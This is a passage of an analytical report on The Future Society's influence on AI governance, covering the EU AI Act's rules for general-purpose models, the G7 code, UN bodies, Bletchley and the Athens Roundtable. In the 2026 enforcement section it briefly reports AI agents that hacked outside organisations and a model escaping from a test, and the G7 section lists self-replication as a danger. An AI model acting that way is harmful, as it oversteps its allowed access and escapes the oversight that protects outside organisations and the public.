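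Hacker also thought 10^25 too high and urged the Commission to lower it to 10^24, which would have brought in models such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. Hacker cited the TFS study for its count of models and its finding that compliance would cost roughly 1% of development costs, and concluded that everyone, "including Mistral, Aleph Alpha etc.", could and should pay for basic safety practices. That may well be right, but the 1% figure does not establish it, because it is based on a staff the size of OpenAI's. Hacker's economic argument is stronger, since a developer can fix a fault once at the source, while its customers would have to fix it a thousand times.

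The agreement did adopt TFS's idea that compute should be a replaceable measure. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark performance or number of users. A provider can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If the Commission uses its powers, they address much of the criticism of a fixed number.

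TFS got less than it wanted on evaluation. Nicolas Moës had complained that developers refused third-party scrutiny, and the cost study included an outside evaluation for every model. The agreement requires evaluation and red-teaming only for models with systemic risk, and developers may do the testing themselves. Hacker criticised self-testing too, arguing that outsiders would make the assessment less biased.

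The agreement exempted open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Under the final Act, their developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. TFS had defined its tiers by generality and compute, so by that definition making a model open-source would not have moved it to a lighter tier. The exemption was closer to the October proposal from the European AI Forum and its co-signatories, though their plan would also have exempted the most powerful open models.

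The AI Office was probably TFS's most complete success, judging only by how closely the result matched the request. The agreement created an office to supervise the most advanced models and a scientific panel of independent experts to advise it on evaluations and which models to designate. The panel matched the pool of independent researchers that Moës had valued. But the office became part of the Commission, so it lacks the separate legal status that Moës had raised as a key question.

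On 30 January 2024, The Future Society (TFS) urged the member states and Parliament to approve the Act. It praised the "nuanced approach" to general-purpose AI models and did not repeat its call for a lower threshold. It presented the small number of companies under the strict rules as an advantage, because smaller firms would gain legal clarity when they used the models. This change of emphasis after two months was sensible because the text was no longer open to much change, and TFS warned that a new law would take at least two more years. The ambassadors of the member states approved the text on 2 February.

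### The rules in late 2026

The duties for GPAI models have applied since August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how providers can meet them. TFS took part in the debate over the Code's drafting and, in response to the third draft, recommended improvements in five areas. The final Code came closer than the Act to what Moës had asked for, because it commits signatories to independent outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, with some exceptions.

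Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Mistral signed although it had fought hard against rules for models in 2023.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.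 The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear how far the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, because the law exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The AI Office has grown to 145 people, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

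TFS now campaigns mainly for enforcement. In November 2026 it signed an open letter to EU leaders with other organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. Uuk (2026) summarised the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers report about their compute and evaluation results, since the strictest duties depend on those reports. Moës has become vice-chair of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

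The number of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has grown quickly. TFS counted two in December 2023, the estimates that Stanford CRFM used put the number at eight in August 2024, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. The total is almost certainly much higher now. The 10^25 threshold therefore covers far more models than TFS's threshold of 10^24 would have covered when TFS proposed it. But training methods have improved, so a developer can train a more capable model with 10^24 FLOP than it could in 2023. The provider of such a model still has only the lighter duties on documentation and copyright, unless the Commission designates the model individually.

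## Work on the G7, UN and Bletchley processes and the Athens Roundtable, 2023 to early 2024

While the EU was negotiating a binding law on foundation models in 2023, other groups of governments were drafting voluntary texts on them. The Future Society (TFS) contributed to some of these texts and held its own conference in Washington a week before the EU reached its agreement. TFS's effect is harder to trace here than in the EU negotiations, because many more governments and organisations took part and the texts were general enough to please most of them.

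### The G7 code of conduct

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, according to the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*. On 30 October they welcomed guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, including foundation models.

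The code lists eleven actions. The first is to find and reduce risks before and after release, through internal and independent external tests. Developers should check for dangers such as a model copying itself or helping someone attack computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. After release, they should watch for misuse and share information about incidents. They should also publish what their models can and cannot do, disclose their risk management policies, protect the models against theft and, where feasible, mark AI-generated content. The last action covers personal data and intellectual property. According to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*, it includes "appropriate transparency of training datasets".

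Much of this overlaps with Parliament's Article 28b, and Nicolas Moës of TFS had accused the leading developers of refusing this kind of outside scrutiny. But a company could ignore the code without penalty. The G7 promised tools for holding companies to account but had none ready, and it let each government apply the code in its own way.

The Future Society (TFS) publicised its contribution to the code in January 2024, nearly three months after the G7 issued the code. It is unclear when TFS sent its comments. It could have sent them before the code was issued, since the European Commission surveyed outside groups on the draft principles for a week in mid-October, or afterwards, since the G7 intended to keep updating the code with outside input. Without a date, there are no grounds for crediting TFS with any of the October wording.

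The code was also awkward for TFS, which wanted binding rules on foundation models. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy, all G7 members, pointed to the Hiroshima principles as a possible basis for the self-regulation they wanted instead. Improving the code therefore also improved the alternative to binding rules. Still, most leading developers were American, and the AI Act would apply to them only when they brought models to the EU market. Elsewhere, a voluntary code was probably the most TFS could hope for in the short term.

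According to *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider framework around the code on 1 December 2023, and a "Friends Group" of other countries later supported it. Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* argued that the task that year was to turn principles into concrete practices for developers and governments.

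The main result so far is a reporting framework run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A diagram in ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Canadian government guide, shows the framework as the last stage of the process. The OECD opened it in February 2025, and twenty organisations took part in the first round. The reports are weak evidence of compliance because the companies describe their own conduct, but they let outsiders compare companies' practices.

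### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 experts came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the UN's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. In their interim report that December, *Governing AI for Humanity*, they warned that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems challenge traditional models of regulation. They listed seven functions that international institutions should perform, from regular scientific assessments to the enforcement of norms, which they expected to be the hardest. They did not yet propose a new agency, but they did not rule out that the world would eventually need binding rules.

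Guterres had also proposed a Global Digital Compact, an agreement between governments on digital technology in general. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* explains that governments, companies and civil society were to prepare it together, and that member states would agree on it at a summit in New York in September 2024.

TFS first contributed to the compact through a joint submission in April 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which has also funded TFS, designed and coordinated the consultation behind the submission. Twenty-five organisations took part, including TFS, and their representatives could comment anonymously in every round. Anonymity may have made the discussion franker, but outsiders cannot tell which proposals came from TFS.

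TFS published its own input to the UN's initiatives around 1 March 2024. The advisory body was accepting comments on its interim report until 31 March, according to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, and the first full draft of the compact did not appear until April. TFS could therefore have affected the final versions of both the report and the compact, though it may have been too late to affect the G7 code.

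### The General Assembly resolution of March 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other countries backed the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, as UN News (2024) reported. Within a week, The Future Society announced that the resolution reflected its feedback.

The text supports this claim only loosely. The Assembly encouraged governments to promote the evaluation and reduction of risks before AI systems are released, and ways for users and third parties to report vulnerabilities and incidents afterwards. It also called on governments to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. TFS had pressed for testing and outside scrutiny in Brussels, so it had reason to be pleased. But the resolution lacks the distinctive parts of TFS's programme, which were tiers,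 a compute threshold and a supervisory body. It is also not binding and does not cover military AI.

Other groups also saw their priorities in the resolution. In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 welcomed the consistent references to human rights and described the measures as a "useful menu of options" for states and companies. It mentioned design-stage risk assessments and feedback after deployment, the parts of the text closest to TFS's requests.

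The G7 code is a more likely source for these passages than any single organisation. Several of the resolution's measures closely resemble the code's, including those on security, vulnerabilities found after release and identifying AI-generated content. The United States had agreed to the code less than five months earlier. TFS might have influenced the resolution indirectly through the code, but only if it had commented on the code in time.

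A passage added to the draft after TFS commented, in wording similar to TFS's, would be better evidence of influence. TFS claimed less in its announcement. The word "reflected" would be accurate even if TFS and the American drafters had wanted the same things from the start.

The UN process has since produced two permanent bodies. In its final report of September 2024, the advisory body made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a global policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries develop AI. Member states committed to the panel and the dialogue in the compact that month. For funding, according to slides by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, they asked the Secretary-General only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposed fund into account.

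The General Assembly established the dialogue and the 40-member scientific panel in the same 2025 resolution. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reported that the UN later invited written contributions to the dialogue. The panel assesses evidence and has no power over developers, much like the international panel that Moës had called too weak in 2023. However, TFS itself had published an argument for an intergovernmental panel on AI several years before.

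### The Bletchley summit

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, intentional or not. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches would differ. They said developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but imposed no duties on them.

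TFS has no documented role at the Bletchley summit. It publicised its work on the G7 and the UN, but none of its posts has Bletchley in the title. Its press release of 13 November, Newswire's *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023), mentions the summit only in a list of the year's developments. If TFS had taken part, it would probably have said so in this release, which came out eleven days after the summit and advertised a conference on the same subject. Many similar groups were also absent, and TIME reported criticism that the summit had not included enough of civil society.

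The Bletchley summit began a series that continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. In Seoul, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The later summits gave more attention to investment and the benefits of AI. Bletchley also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, first published in full in January 2025. The UK and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. Other governments created their own, and the institutes formed a network in 2024.

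The Future Society was much more involved in this later work. It published a report on the safety institutes in November 2024 and ran a consultation before the Paris summit. It then compared the summit's results with the priorities the public had expressed.

### The Athens Roundtable in Washington

TFS's largest international project of 2023 was an event of its own, the fifth Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held at the George Washington University on 30 November and 1 December, a year after the release of ChatGPT. It was meant to examine the risks of foundation models and generative AI and discuss how to govern them. According to Homo Digitalis (2023), a Greek digital rights group that co-hosted the event, anyone could register for free and follow it online. The group listed the themes as measurement and evaluation, regulatory compliance, law enforcement and international collaboration.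 IISTP's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), an announcement by the university institute that also co-hosted the event, added the growing power of large technology companies to these themes.

The other co-hosts included UNESCO, the OECD, the World Bank, the engineering association IEEE, two large law firms and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of TFS's funders. The Greek embassy was the patron. A Google representative spoke, but none of the co-hosts named in the press release was an AI developer, which gave TFS some independence from the companies it wanted governments to regulate.

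The announced speakers included several people directly involved in the negotiations described above. Amandeep Singh Gill was the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher, sat on the UN advisory body. Dragoș Tudorache was one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, and the final trilogue began five days after the Roundtable closed. The programme also listed Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and by then one of the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI. These were relevant people for TFS to reach, but the programme is not evidence that the Roundtable changed their views.

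Five members of Congress also took part, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had failed to protect privacy or limit the power of social media companies in time, and other lawmakers also wanted to avoid repeating that mistake. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working with two Republicans and another Democrat on a ban on deceptive AI content about candidates in federal elections. Senator Brian Schatz called for "future-proof principles". He had introduced bills that would require labels on AI-generated content and assign a federal commission to design AI rules.

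The proposals for labels and for rules on election content dealt mainly with how people use AI, while TFS focused on model developers. Schatz's commission came closest to what TFS wanted, since it would have given the United States something like the European AI Office. None of these bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

TFS published a report on the Roundtable, *Towards Effective Governance of Foundation Models and Generative AI*, in March 2024. The EU institutions had already settled the text of the AI Act, so the report came too late to influence it, but governments still had to decide how to enforce the Act and the UN was still drafting its compact.

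The Roundtable has since become smaller and more closely tied to the official summits. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports 140 participants at the seventh edition, in London in December 2025, compared with more than 1,000 at the fourth. An announcement with the same title on the OECD's website described the London event as an official pre-summit event for the New Delhi summit, part of the series that began at Bletchley in 2023.

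### US agencies and Rwanda

TFS also answered three requests from US agencies in the summer of 2023. It wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) about AI accountability, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) about national priorities for AI, and to a working group on generative AI at the standards agency NIST. The NTIA received more than 1,400 comments, so its later support for independent evaluations of high-risk AI is weak evidence of TFS's influence. By March 2024 TFS had joined the consortium of NIST's new AI Safety Institute, along with more than 200 other organisations. TFS had a much more direct role in Rwanda, where it helped the government develop a national AI policy. This work included a workshop with officials and other interested groups in early 2021, and the cabinet approved the policy in April 2023. The policy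 covers skills, computing infrastructure, data, the use of AI in the public and private sectors, and ethical guidelines. Rwanda's main aim was to develop and use AI, which made the task different from restraining the largest developers. TFS's contribution is easier to establish there than in any of the international texts, because the government asked for its help with the whole document and then adopted it.
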